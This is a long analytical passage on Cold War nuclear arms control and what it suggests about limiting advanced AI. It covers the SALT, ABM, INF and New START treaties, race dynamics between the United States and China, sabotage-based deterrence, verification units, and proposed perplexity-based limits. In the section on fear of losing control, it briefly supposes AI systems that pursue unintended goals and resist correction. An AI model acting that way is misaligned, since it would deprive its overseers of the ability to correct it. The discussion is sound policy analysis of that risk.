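The methods differ, so the table is only a guide to the trend. Both treaties undercounted weapons on bombers, for example. Most of the growth came before 1986, by which time each side had roughly 10,000 strategic warheads. A large part of the Soviet increase came from one missile, the SS-18. By 1990, 308 of them carried ten warheads each, nearly half of all Soviet ICBM warheads. START I cut the number of SS-18s to 154.

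### Why the cuts came when they did

Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985. He argued that neither superpower could make itself safe by frightening the other, and that the Soviet Union needed only enough weapons to retaliate. In January 1986 he proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000. Reagan also wanted to abolish them eventually, and the two men discussed eliminating their strategic weapons within ten years when they met at Reykjavik that October. The talks broke down over the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's programme for missile defences in space, because Gorbachev wanted to confine its tests to laboratories. In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped making limits on SDI a condition for an agreement on intermediate-range missiles, and he and Reagan signed the INF Treaty that December.

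Economic strain also gave Mikhail Gorbachev a reason to end the rivalry. The Soviet economy had been slowing since the 1970s, and many Western estimates put military spending at 15 per cent or more of national output, against about 6 per cent in the United States. But another leader might have responded differently, as Leonid Brezhnev had faced the same slowdown and kept building weapons. The INF Treaty also saved little money, since conventional forces cost far more than the missiles it abolished. Gorbachev could cut those forces only if he expected better relations with the West, and in December 1988 he announced that he would cut 500,000 troops.

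Some American conservatives credit Reagan's military build-up, especially SDI. SDI clearly worried Gorbachev at Reykjavik, but he dropped his condition four months later even though the programme continued. Maurer notes in *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) that its technologies were still not ready to deploy when Reagan left office.

The fastest cuts came without a treaty. After a failed coup in Moscow in August 1991, President George H. W. Bush feared that the Soviet government might lose control of its short-range nuclear weapons. On 27 September he announced that the United States would withdraw most of its own from ships and bases abroad, and eight days later Gorbachev made similar promises. The American stockpile fell from 19,008 warheads in 1991 to 13,708 in 1992, according to the Energy Department. START I took effect only in December 1994. The stockpile halved between 2003 and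 2009, again without a treaty limiting it.

These decisions suggest that governments cut weapons they no longer want, with or without a treaty. But the promises of 1991 included no inspections, and American officials later doubted that Russia had kept all of them. START I covered the strategic weapons, with inspectors. It also proved useful in a way nobody had planned when the Soviet Union broke up and left strategic weapons in Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. In 1992 all three joined the treaty and agreed to give up the weapons.

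New START provides better evidence that a treaty can restrain a government that has become hostile. Russia's relations with the United States collapsed after it seized Crimea in 2014, but it still met the treaty's February 2018 deadline for having no more than 1,550 deployed warheads. Under the treaty's counting rules, Russia had 1,796 in September 2016 and 1,444 by the deadline. The earlier count may have been above the limit only because Russia was bringing in new missiles before retiring old ones.

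### Four readings of the record

Supporters of the treaties argue that they made the rivalry safer and more predictable even while the arsenals grew. By limiting missile defences, the ABM Treaty weakened one of the main reasons to add warheads, and known ceilings gave planners less cause to prepare for the worst. The ceilings also had some effect on the forces. The Soviet navy removed missiles from older submarines as new ones entered service, to stay within the SALT limits. The United States dismantled submarines for the same reason until November 1986, when Reagan deliberately exceeded a limit in SALT II. After 1977 neither government was legally obliged to keep to these limits.

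This reading holds only if governments can tell which weapons are stabilising, and Maurer notes that many scholars doubt they can. MIRVs are also evidence against it, because negotiators who cared most about stability would have limited them first.

A second group of historians thinks that governments used the talks to steer the competition towards areas where they expected to lead. Maurer's main case is the ABM Treaty, the usual example for those who credit the treaties with stability. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, and his deputy David Packard believed that American computing, electronics and precision manufacturing would eventually produce a much better missile defence than the Soviet Union could build. After the Senate nearly blocked the Safeguard missile defence system in 1969, they concluded that Congress would not pay for such a defence soon, so they backed a treaty that would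 hold the Soviet Union to the same low level of missile defence that Congress would allow.

When senators seemed more willing in 1970 to defend missile fields, Laird and Packard tried to get out of the low limit. They later proposed terms that would have let the United States place short-range interceptors, thousands in all, beside every ICBM silo, while the Soviet Union kept its one site at Moscow. Nixon and Kissinger knew that the Soviets would never agree. But the Pentagon did win the right to keep testing at agreed ranges and to research new technologies up to the point of testing, as well as a clause allowing withdrawal. Maurer concludes that the treaty succeeded because its American supporters had different timescales in mind. The arms control agency got immediate limits, which it regarded as permanent, while the Pentagon saw them as a pause until the technology and the politics improved.

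The historian James Cameron argues in *The Double Game* that Nixon never accepted mutual vulnerability as a principle, and agreed to limits because Congress and the public would no longer pay for superiority. Green's history of the 1970s shows that the United States competed instead in missile accuracy, submarine tracking and command systems. These accounts fit the American documents well. The evidence on Soviet motives is thin, as Maurer admits, so it is hard to say whether Moscow was doing the same.

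Alva Myrdal, a Swedish diplomat who spent more than a decade in disarmament talks and shared the 1982 Nobel Peace Prize, had a harsher explanation. In *The Game of Disarmament* (1976), she argued that the superpowers held talks to satisfy the public and the countries without nuclear weapons, then set ceilings high enough to permit the build-up they had planned anyway. Her best example is the Vladivostok limit on MIRV systems, which was higher than either side's existing force. Podvig's later findings also support her. Soviet planners had intended to have 6,200 to 6,500 ICBM warheads in the early 1980s, and in 1990 they had 6,612, so the SALT ceilings seem to have barely constrained their plans. Her account fits the ABM Treaty less well, since the Nixon administration gave up a missile defence that it had already begun to build. It also cannot explain the INF Treaty or START I, both signed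 after her death in 1986.

In *House of Cards* (1992), the strategist Colin Gray argued that arms control between real enemies was bound to fail, because the hostility that makes governments want limits also prevents them from agreeing on any that matter. Once the hostility fades, he thought, they can agree easily but hardly need to.

*Enduring Arms Control Myths* (Dodge, 2026), a study for the National Institute for Public Policy, traces treaty violations over a century. Germany broke the Versailles Treaty from the start, and Japan later built beyond its naval limits. Dodge argues that democracies keep their promises, while authoritarian governments break theirs when convenient and rarely face consequences, because elected leaders dislike admitting that their own agreement has failed. She recommends that every American negotiating team have a "red team" to challenge its assumptions, and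 that Congress ask in advance how the government would respond to likely violations. Both proposals are sensible even if the treaties worked better than she thinks.

Her evidence on the Cold War is more selective. She observes that Soviet warheads increased after 1972, although many Americans had hoped that limiting missile defences would stop the build-up. But the United States was fitting MIRVs to its own missiles in the same years. She also writes that the ABM Treaty prohibited American research on missile defence, whereas Maurer shows that it permitted research and some testing. The Soviet Union did violate the treaty by building the Krasnoyarsk radar, which it later dismantled.

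### What evidence would separate them?

The totals alone fit all four readings, so the most useful evidence would be each government's plans for its forces before it signed a treaty. If the forces ended up at the planned level, Myrdal or Gray is probably right, but if they ended up lower, the treaty may have restrained them. Podvig's figures allow this comparison for Soviet ICBMs in the 1970s, and they support the critics.

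The treaty's effect on missile defence is less clear. The United States had planned more than four times as many interceptors as the treaty allowed. But Congress voted to shut the only American site in 1975, just as it became operational, so Congress might have stopped the programme without a treaty. The Soviet Union had scaled back its Moscow system by 1970, before the treaty was signed.

To test Maurer's reading, historians would need to know how each side used the money and engineers that a limit freed, and whether leaders had planned that use. American archives have supplied much of this evidence, but Soviet records remain scarce. Gray's argument is the hardest to test because it can fit almost any case. If two enemies sign a treaty, he can call the treaty unimportant. A fair test is whether a hostile government ever accepted a limit that required it to give something up. The Soviet submarines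 and the Russian reductions of 2016 to 2018 are two modest examples.

The evidence largely supports Gray's view of when governments reach ambitious agreements, since neither superpower destroyed a class of missiles until relations had begun to improve. But he was wrong to infer that the agreements did nothing. Inspectors continued to visit Russian bases under New START for six years after Russia annexed Crimea. Myrdal's description best fits the offensive limits of the 1970s, but the evidence does not establish her charge of bad faith, since negotiators may have set high ceilings simply because they could not agree on lower ones.

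### How the treaties ended

The ABM Treaty ended much as its Pentagon supporters had hoped. By the late 1990s many American officials thought missile-defence technology was ready, and they worried about missiles from countries such as North Korea. President Clinton tried to amend the treaty to allow a limited national defence, but Russia refused. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice, and the United States left in June 2002. Russia responded by abandoning START II, which would have banned land-based MIRVs but had never entered into force.

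Dodge points out that the withdrawal did not start an arms race. In May 2002, three weeks before it took effect, Bush and Vladimir Putin signed the Moscow Treaty, which reduced deployed warheads. But some of the Russian response came only in 2018, when Putin presented several new weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-armed underwater drone, and said that Russia had developed them because of the American withdrawal. He might have wanted new weapons anyway, but missile defences probably explain why he chose designs that go around them.

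The INF Treaty ended in August 2019, after the United States had spent five years trying to make Russia give up its banned cruise missile. Russia denied the charge and complained that American missile defence launchers in Romania could fire cruise missiles. An underlying problem, which neither country could solve alone, was that China had never joined the treaty and had built a large force of missiles in the banned range. American commanders in the Pacific therefore increasingly saw the treaty as a disadvantage. Sixteen days after it ended, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile that would have violated it, using the same family of launcher as in Romania.

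New START lasted longer. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the coronavirus pandemic, and in February 2021 the two governments extended the treaty for five years, the only extension it allowed. A year later Russia invaded Ukraine, and the United States broke off talks on what might follow the treaty. In August 2022 Russia refused to let inspections resume, and in February 2023 Putin suspended Russian participation. He said Russia could not admit American inspectors while the West was helping Ukraine to attack Russian bomber bases, but he promised to keep to the numerical limits.

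In September 2025 Putin offered to observe those limits for one more year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. According to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), President Trump turned the offer down, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio called for a new kind of arms control that included China. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without any talks on a successor.

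At the time, American envoys had reportedly reached an informal understanding with Russia not to exceed the limits for six months. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, a podcast recorded that week, thought it would mean little. Like Putin's offer, it kept the treaty's numerical limits but not its definitions or inspections. Lewis gives the example of the Oreshnik, a Russian missile stationed in Belarus, which Moscow can call intermediate-range or intercontinental as it likes. On 5 August, when the six months would have run out, the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that the two governments were holding no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals.

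Accepting Putin's offer would probably have constrained the United States little for a year, because its forces were already within the limits and loading more warheads takes time. The United States objected that the offer did nothing about China and that compliance could not be checked. These were reasonable objections to a permanent arrangement, but weaker ones to a pause meant to leave time for negotiation.

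Either side can now add warheads to its existing missiles. Lewis thinks the US Navy could also reopen the four launch tubes it disabled on each submarine under New START. On 14 submarines, that would make room for 56 more missiles, which would carry roughly 220 to 280 warheads at the present average of four or five each. Russia would have no inspectors to check whether this had happened.

### The arsenals in 2026, and China

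*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), the annual survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimates that nine countries had 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles, some 130 more than a year earlier, and the rest were retired. The overall total is still falling because the United States and Russia are dismantling warheads they retired long ago, but the number available for use is rising.

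The German broadcaster DW reports that the United States and Russia hold about 83 per cent of the world's usable warheads, and that China is modernising its forces faster than any other country. Vision IAS's *Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) Yearbook 2026 Released* (2026) gives SIPRI's estimate for China as 620 warheads, up from about 350 four years earlier. China is also building new missile silos, but its stockpile is still about a sixth the size of the American one.

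China cites that gap as its reason for refusing three-way talks on reductions. The Soviet Union took much the same position in 1964, when it rejected a freeze that would have left it far behind. China discussed nuclear arms control with American officials in November 2023 but declined to continue because of American arms sales to Taiwan. In 2026 the two governments have been talking quietly about China's growing arsenal and about an American claim that China carried out a small nuclear test in 2020, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). Chinese officials denied press reports that Beijing had offered mutual visits to weapons laboratories.

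Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Their joint declaration repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 statement that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". It promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. It set no limits, and Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) adds that it gave no timetable. Putin acknowledged that its goals were not ambitious. The three countries have discussed nuclear matters with Britain and France since 2010 without agreeing on limits. In 2022 all five declared that they wanted a world without nuclear weapons, an aim the Shenzhen declaration left out.

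More promisingly, the Arms Control Association noticed that Xi's statement at the summit did not repeat China's longstanding demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will negotiate. This may have been a deliberate signal or a simple omission. That morning Trump had told Fox News that the Chinese were offering to stop building weapons if the United States gave up 2,000 of its own. "You only need about ten," he said, but he called such a reduction hard to make. If China did make that offer, accepting it would leave the United States with about 1,700 warheads, nearly three times as many as China.

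The next day Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, said the summit might become a starting point, but he saw no grounds to expect formal talks soon, either with the United States alone or with China as well (RIA Novosti, *Рябков оценил возможность возобновления диалога по ядерным вооружениям*, 2026). By early December neither Russia nor China had begun negotiations with the United States. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, has proposed that all five governments freeze the size of their nuclear forces while they negotiate. A freeze would stop the growth of the Chinese arsenal, which is what Washington most wants. It would also hold China at about a sixth of the American total, so Beijing would need some assurance that American and Russian cuts would follow.

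## In what respects is advanced AI like a nuclear arsenal?

Advanced AI most closely resembles a nuclear arsenal in the fears it raises. The two leading countries, now the United States and China, each worry that the other will gain a decisive advantage, and a serious mistake by either could harm people everywhere. The resemblance is much weaker in the features that made the 1972 arms limits possible. No known level of AI is "enough", a country that falls behind may have no equivalent of nuclear retaliation to protect it, and companies and armed forces use the same systems.

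Most of the concern is about AI systems that do not exist yet. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match the most competent people at most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence would far exceed them. A trained AI system, or model, consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Developers produce the weights by running training programs on many specialised chips in data centres.

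| Feature | Nuclear arsenals in 1972 | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Is there an "enough"? | Yes, for retaliation | None known overall, perhaps for particular uses |
| Can the side that is behind stay safe? | Yes, if enough of its weapons would survive an attack | Disputed |
| Can outsiders count it? | Launchers yes, warheads no | Large data centres yes, capability no |
| Do civilian and military versions differ? | Yes, silos had no civilian use | Hardly |
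| Who owns it? | Governments | Mostly private companies |
| How fast does it change? | New missiles took years | New models appear every few months |
| Can others copy or steal it? | Spies could steal designs but still had to build the weapon | Anyone with access can copy the weights |

### Is there a level of AI that is enough?

The damage a nuclear arsenal could do in retaliation reached a plateau because there are only so many large cities to hit. AI is not limited to a fixed set of targets. Governments and companies want it for medicine, weapons design, spying and much else, and each advance may open up new uses.

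AI can also help to improve AI, whereas extra warheads never sped up the design of the next missile. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe a possible "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems design better successors, which in turn design better ones. They think the heavy use of AI in AI engineering may be an early stage of it. They cite a 2023 survey of AI experts, more than half of whom saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

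The value of AI may also depend on how far ahead a country is. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) questions whether any fixed level of capability would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate every rival. If capability came in numbered levels, a country at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. By contrast, 400 warheads that reach their targets do the same damage whether the enemy owns 500 or 5,000. If the paper is right, no level of AI is enough by itself to secure dominance, and an agreement would have to keep the gap between the two countries small.

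Even if there were a single decisive level of AI, it would be a poor basis for an agreement, because the first country to reach it could prevent the other from doing so. With nuclear weapons, both superpowers could reach assured destruction and coexist.

Capability may still level off for particular uses. A system that already finds nearly every silo in a set of satellite photographs has little room to improve. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organisation RAND, Mazarr thinks that biology, scientific discovery and strategic decisions involve too much chance and too many interacting causes for extra intelligence to bring proportionate gains. He adds that many advantages will take years to arrive because discoveries need testing and products need factories. Such delays postpone the gains from greater capability but don't end them, so a better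 weapon design is still worth having even if the weapon takes two years to manufacture.

Some analysts argue that each advance at the frontier takes more computing power and data than the last. If so, followers can catch up more easily, but this would not amount to a plateau, because the next advance may still be very valuable.

AI has no known plateau, so there is no surplus like the one that made a cap tolerable in 1972. Under a cap on AI, both countries would give up something they still wanted, and a small hidden lead might matter.

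### Could fear of losing control supply a limit?

Danger, rather than saturation, could set an upper limit. Developers might build a system that pursues goals they did not intend and resists correction. Rendall and colleagues regard this loss of control as the one danger of an AI race that earlier arms races did not pose. If both governments believed that nobody could control a system above a certain capability, neither would have a reason to build one. Safety research could raise this limit over time by showing developers how to control more capable systems, and the two governments might disagree about where the limit lay.

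Whether the fear would restrain anyone depends on who is exposed to the danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum score the outcomes for each country as 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both race and 0 if only the other races. Racing is then the better choice whatever the other country does. They lower the score for a mutual race to 1 to allow for the risk of catastrophe, but both countries still race because being left behind scores 0.

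Suppose racing alone is dangerous too, so its score falls from 4 to 2. A country that expects its rival to hold back now does better by holding back as well, so each country mainly needs assurance that the other will hold back. If losing control of AI is also worse than losing to the rival, the score for a mutual race falls below 0 and racing makes no sense. The scores only rank the outcomes, but for them to change this way, governments would have to fear their own systems as well as a reckless competitor's.

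*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a gloomier result by comparing an AI race with a nuclear standoff. Let *π* be the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy, *D* the damage from retaliation if it fails, and *I* the cost of the attempt. Striking first is worthwhile only if the prize is greater than

[*I* + (1 − *π*) × *D*] / *π*

If *π* is 10 per cent and *I* is 1, the prize must exceed 910 when *D* is 100, and 9,010 when *D* is 1,000. The worse a nuclear war would be, the stronger the reason to wait, because a country that waits survives. In the paper's AI race, the loser cannot retaliate. Waiting also does not make a catastrophe less likely, because the rival may cause it anyway, so greater shared danger does not necessarily lead to restraint.

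This result depends on assuming that the winner dominates completely and that one country's restraint does not affect the other's. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute both assumptions. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. In Washington, though, fear of losing to China seems stronger than fear of losing control of AI. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

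### Could a country survive its rival's advantage?

During the Cold War, a country with fewer warheads could still protect itself with submarines its enemy could not find. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, so whichever falls behind in AI could rely on them too, unless AI removed that protection. Rendall and colleagues describe fears that a superintelligence could locate submarines and mobile launchers, or design a missile defence that stopped almost every missile. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could defeat such efforts. Whether they would may remain uncertain until such systems exist, and in a crisis, a government could be quicker to fire simply because it feared losing its deterrent.

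A lead in AI might also be short-lived. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies generally reach level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five means withstanding the most determined efforts of a well-resourced state. A rival could therefore steal the leader's model weights and catch up. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so that no single advance would let one country dominate. The opposite view is that fully automated AI research could turn a lead of a few months into one that no rival could overcome. If that is right, a country might have to act before its rival succeeds.

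### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI executive Alexandr Wang proposed a way to deter a bid for dominance. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, restate the argument:

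1. A country with the only superintelligence could dominate all others, and they could not trust it to refrain.
2. Its rivals would rather sabotage the project than let it succeed.
3. They would be able to, because advanced AI depends on huge data centres that are hard to bury, companies with weak security and a fragile supply of chips.
4. A government that expects sabotage has less reason to try for dominance.

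Sabotage could begin with covert interference in training and escalate to the destruction of data centres. The clearest trigger would be a project in which AI systems design their successors without human researchers. Hendrycks and Khoja hope MAIM would gain some years and push governments towards inspections.

MAIM works differently from nuclear deterrence, as Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge. A nuclear power threatens to punish an attack, whereas under MAIM a government disrupts a rival's AI project before it is finished. Mazarr objects that this inverts the logic of the Cold War, when peace rested on neither side being able to gain by striking first. Hardened silos also helped stability by making retaliation more certain, but under MAIM governments are supposed to avoid hardening data centres so much that rivals see it as an escalation.

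The threat may also be too weak to deter. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND point out that a country loses about as much by stopping its project as by having rivals wreck it. Suppose success is worth 100 to a government, the attempt costs 10, and rivals have an 80 per cent chance of stopping it. The expected gain is 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10, so the government still goes ahead. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the government would also have to pay to protect its data centres, and that refusing to negotiate would give others grounds for stronger measures.

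Mazarr doubts that the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists precedents for sabotage, including Allied attacks on Germany's nuclear programme in the Second World War and American cyber operations against the Iranian and North Korean nuclear programmes. Unlike China today, none of those countries could have reliably answered with a nuclear strike on the United States at the time.

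Governments would also need to know how close a rival was to superintelligence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder than the proposal suggests. David Abecassis, another critic, warns that a self-improving project might succeed within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most forecasts this would take months or years. They add that vague threats can deter, as American hints of a nuclear response to a devastating cyberattack seem to have done.

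These problems could lead governments to attack on a false alarm or to miss the real danger. The best argument for MAIM is that a government that feared a rival's superintelligence would be tempted to sabotage it even without a doctrine. That makes MAIM a plausible account of the danger, but it does not show that threats of sabotage would keep the peace.

Mazarr proposes that the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while the United States keeps up in AI, watches its rivals closely, and disperses and defends its data centres. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also puts resilience ahead of winning the race or slowing it. Resilience resembles second-strike capability more than MAIM does, but it would protect a country only if AI gave its rival no sudden, overwhelming advantage.

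### Telling military AI from civilian AI

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) offers a general theory of which technologies governments can agree to limit. Almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, and two features determine how much this hinders agreement. Distinguishability is how easily outsiders can tell the uses apart, given the technology's physical features, how its owners develop and deploy it, and how quickly they could convert it. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors need to see more when the uses are hard to distinguish, and they learn more secrets when the technology is highly integrated.

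Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 weapons technologies and compared the results with the history of attempts to limit them:

| | Few uses | Widely integrated |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | ICBMs from about 1970: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreement possible with little or restricted inspection |
| Hard to distinguish | Production of nuclear material: agreement possible with intrusive inspection | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites from about 1970: the "dead zone", where agreements almost always fail |

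ICBMs became easier to distinguish from space rockets during the 1960s. When the United States proposed its freeze in 1964, Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, so American officials wanted to inspect both. By the early 1970s the missiles were in silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known pads. Vaynman and Volpe attribute the American decision to stop demanding inspections more to this separation than to better satellites. The Soviet Union was also catching up in launchers, which makes it hard to tell how much either change contributed to the decision.

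The superpowers' three attempts to negotiate limits on anti-satellite weapons between 1978 and 1989 provide better evidence. Soviet negotiators wanted to include the American Space Shuttle, because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. The United States refused, but struggled to find a way to prove that the Shuttle was harmless. The two governments signed SALT II in June 1979 while these talks were making little progress, so hostility alone does not explain why the talks failed.

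Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone because military and civilian systems look alike from outside, and an inspector who examined their inner workings might learn about many other weapons and products. They therefore expect attempts to limit military AI to fail, and suggest that governments restrain how others use AI instead of which systems they possess. They admit that governments could then respond only after harm was done. That may be acceptable for many uses of AI, but after a loss of control a government might have no chance to respond.

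Their evidence for AI is weaker than the confident prediction suggests. Only five technologies fell in the dead zone. The study also left out technologies that merely improve other weapons, partly because governments had little reason to limit them, and AI is largely such a technology. Moreover, a limit on all very large AI projects would not require separating military projects from civilian ones. It would still expose secrets to inspectors and, unlike limits on missile launchers, would impose some cost on the civilian economy.

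### Counting, ownership and theft

Rendall and colleagues write that AI "escapes easy counting". Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, contrast AI with nuclear weapons, whose verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check. Under the INF Treaty, for example, inspectors could tell the banned SS-20 from the similar SS-25 by measuring neutrons. No comparable measurement reveals everything an AI system can do. Large data centres are easier to count, but developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same chips, much as MIRVs put more warheads on the same number of launchers.

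Governments owned every launcher that SALT limited, and ICBMs had no consumer market. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) adds that nuclear weapons were so costly and difficult to make that few actors had them. Private companies lead AI development, so a government that signed an agreement would have to restrain businesses whose income depends on progress. Eoin McNamara's *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a paper for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, notes that the US government also hopes to gain military advantages from these companies, which makes it reluctant to regulate them strictly. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) described AI development as spread over tens of firms and countries. But the most advanced systems need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, so a limit on only those systems would affect far fewer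 firms and countries.

A thief who steals a model's weights needs only the chips and the skill to run the model, whereas a spy who steals a bomb design still needs bomb material and factories. Theft makes lasting dominance less likely, which should reassure a country that is behind. But an agreement between the United States and China could fail if one copy of a model reached somebody outside the agreement.

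### Does the comparison help or mislead?

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It concludes that the comparison can help even where the technologies differ, because researchers can use it to borrow concepts, identify policies that will not transfer and find precedents for ambitious proposals. The failure of the Baruch Plan, for instance, is a warning against offers that would lock in one country's lead. Eoin McNamara reviews both sides of the debate and also finds the comparison useful. He recommends that the great powers reduce risk reciprocally, each adopting the same safety principles in return for the others' restraint.

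Critics think the differences matter more. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI has so many uses that the comparison creates false hopes of controlling its spread. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) accuses the American and Chinese governments of a "category error" in treating AI as a class of weapons, and expects China to ignore any limits while others slow down. The objection about spread is strong against plans modelled on treaties that keep other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, but weaker against a comparison with SALT, in which two leading rivals tried to restrain each other.

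In CyberScoop's *Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?* (2023), the political scientist Robert Trager objected that major powers had never agreed to limit the development of a technology that they considered vital to their security and could not replace. His claim largely holds for the superpower treaties, including SALT, which limited surplus launchers and doubtful missile defences but did not ban MIRVs. Unless fear of losing control of AI gives the United States and China a shared limit, they would have to show restraint that the superpowers did not show with MIRVs.

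## What could be verified in an agreement on AI?

Inspectors could probably count the specialised chips that train advanced AI and find the large data centres that house them. They could not yet check what the chips were doing without trusting the developer's records or seeing its secrets, and nobody has a reliable measure of a model's capability. An agreement on AI would therefore have to do what SALT did and limit something countable instead of what governments fear. But computing power, the easiest part of AI to count, is becoming a poorer guide to capability.

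### Choosing a unit

Where SALT counted launchers, negotiators on AI would have at least five units to choose from:

| Unit | How outsiders could check it | What it would miss | Nearest nuclear counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Factory records, serial numbers | What the chips are doing | Missiles leaving a factory |
| Data centres | Satellites, power use | How many chips are inside, and of what type | Silos |
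| Training runs, by amount of computing | Developers' records, logs kept by the chips | Better methods that need less computing | Nuclear tests above a given size |
| Capability | Tests of the finished model | Abilities that the tests fail to bring out | None |
| Use | Records of who runs a model and why | Copied models on hidden chips | The ban on using poison gas |

Negotiators could also limit how a company divides its computing between research, safety work and serving customers. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report this division and that independent auditors check the reports. Lifland argues that nearly any restriction on AI research short of switching off the chips would need such reports, because the obvious way to cheat is to do the forbidden work on chips that nobody monitors.

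### A limit on how well models predict text

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has proposed a way to limit capability more directly. On 22 November 2026 its chief scientist suggested in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that AI companies agree on limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. On 30 November the chief executive, Sam Altman, and the president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want companies to limit how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

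A language model works by giving a probability to every possible next piece of text, or token. If it gives the correct token a probability of one in four every time, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing at random among four options. For a text of *N* tokens, where the model gave the *i*th correct token the probability *p*ᵢ:

loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ

perplexity = e^loss

OpenAI published its own scores for the first time with Pachocki's essay. The scores are logarithms of perplexity, so they are equivalent to the loss, and lower scores mean better predictions. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models, and that each drop came with new skills, from fluent conversation to results on open mathematical problems. The measure has also remained useful for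 comparing models, while many other tests have become too easy to distinguish between them.

Altman and Brockman's proposal is unfinished as a plan for arms limitation. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that they did not state where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

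Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and welcomed the exchange of data, but objected to basing a limit on loss, mainly because it measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. This can add a great deal of capability with almost no change in the loss.

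Kaplan supported this with OpenAI's published losses and an index that combines results from many tests. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures:

| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan also warned that companies under such a limit would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which might produce less safe models. Gerard Smith made the same objection to partial limits in 1969.

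In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied models whose developers publish their weights. Among models with the same perplexity, capability still rose about 52 per cent as fast as at the frontier of open-weight models, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent. If the leading companies' models behave the same way, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a limit on perplexity could still slow progress substantially, but at most by roughly half.

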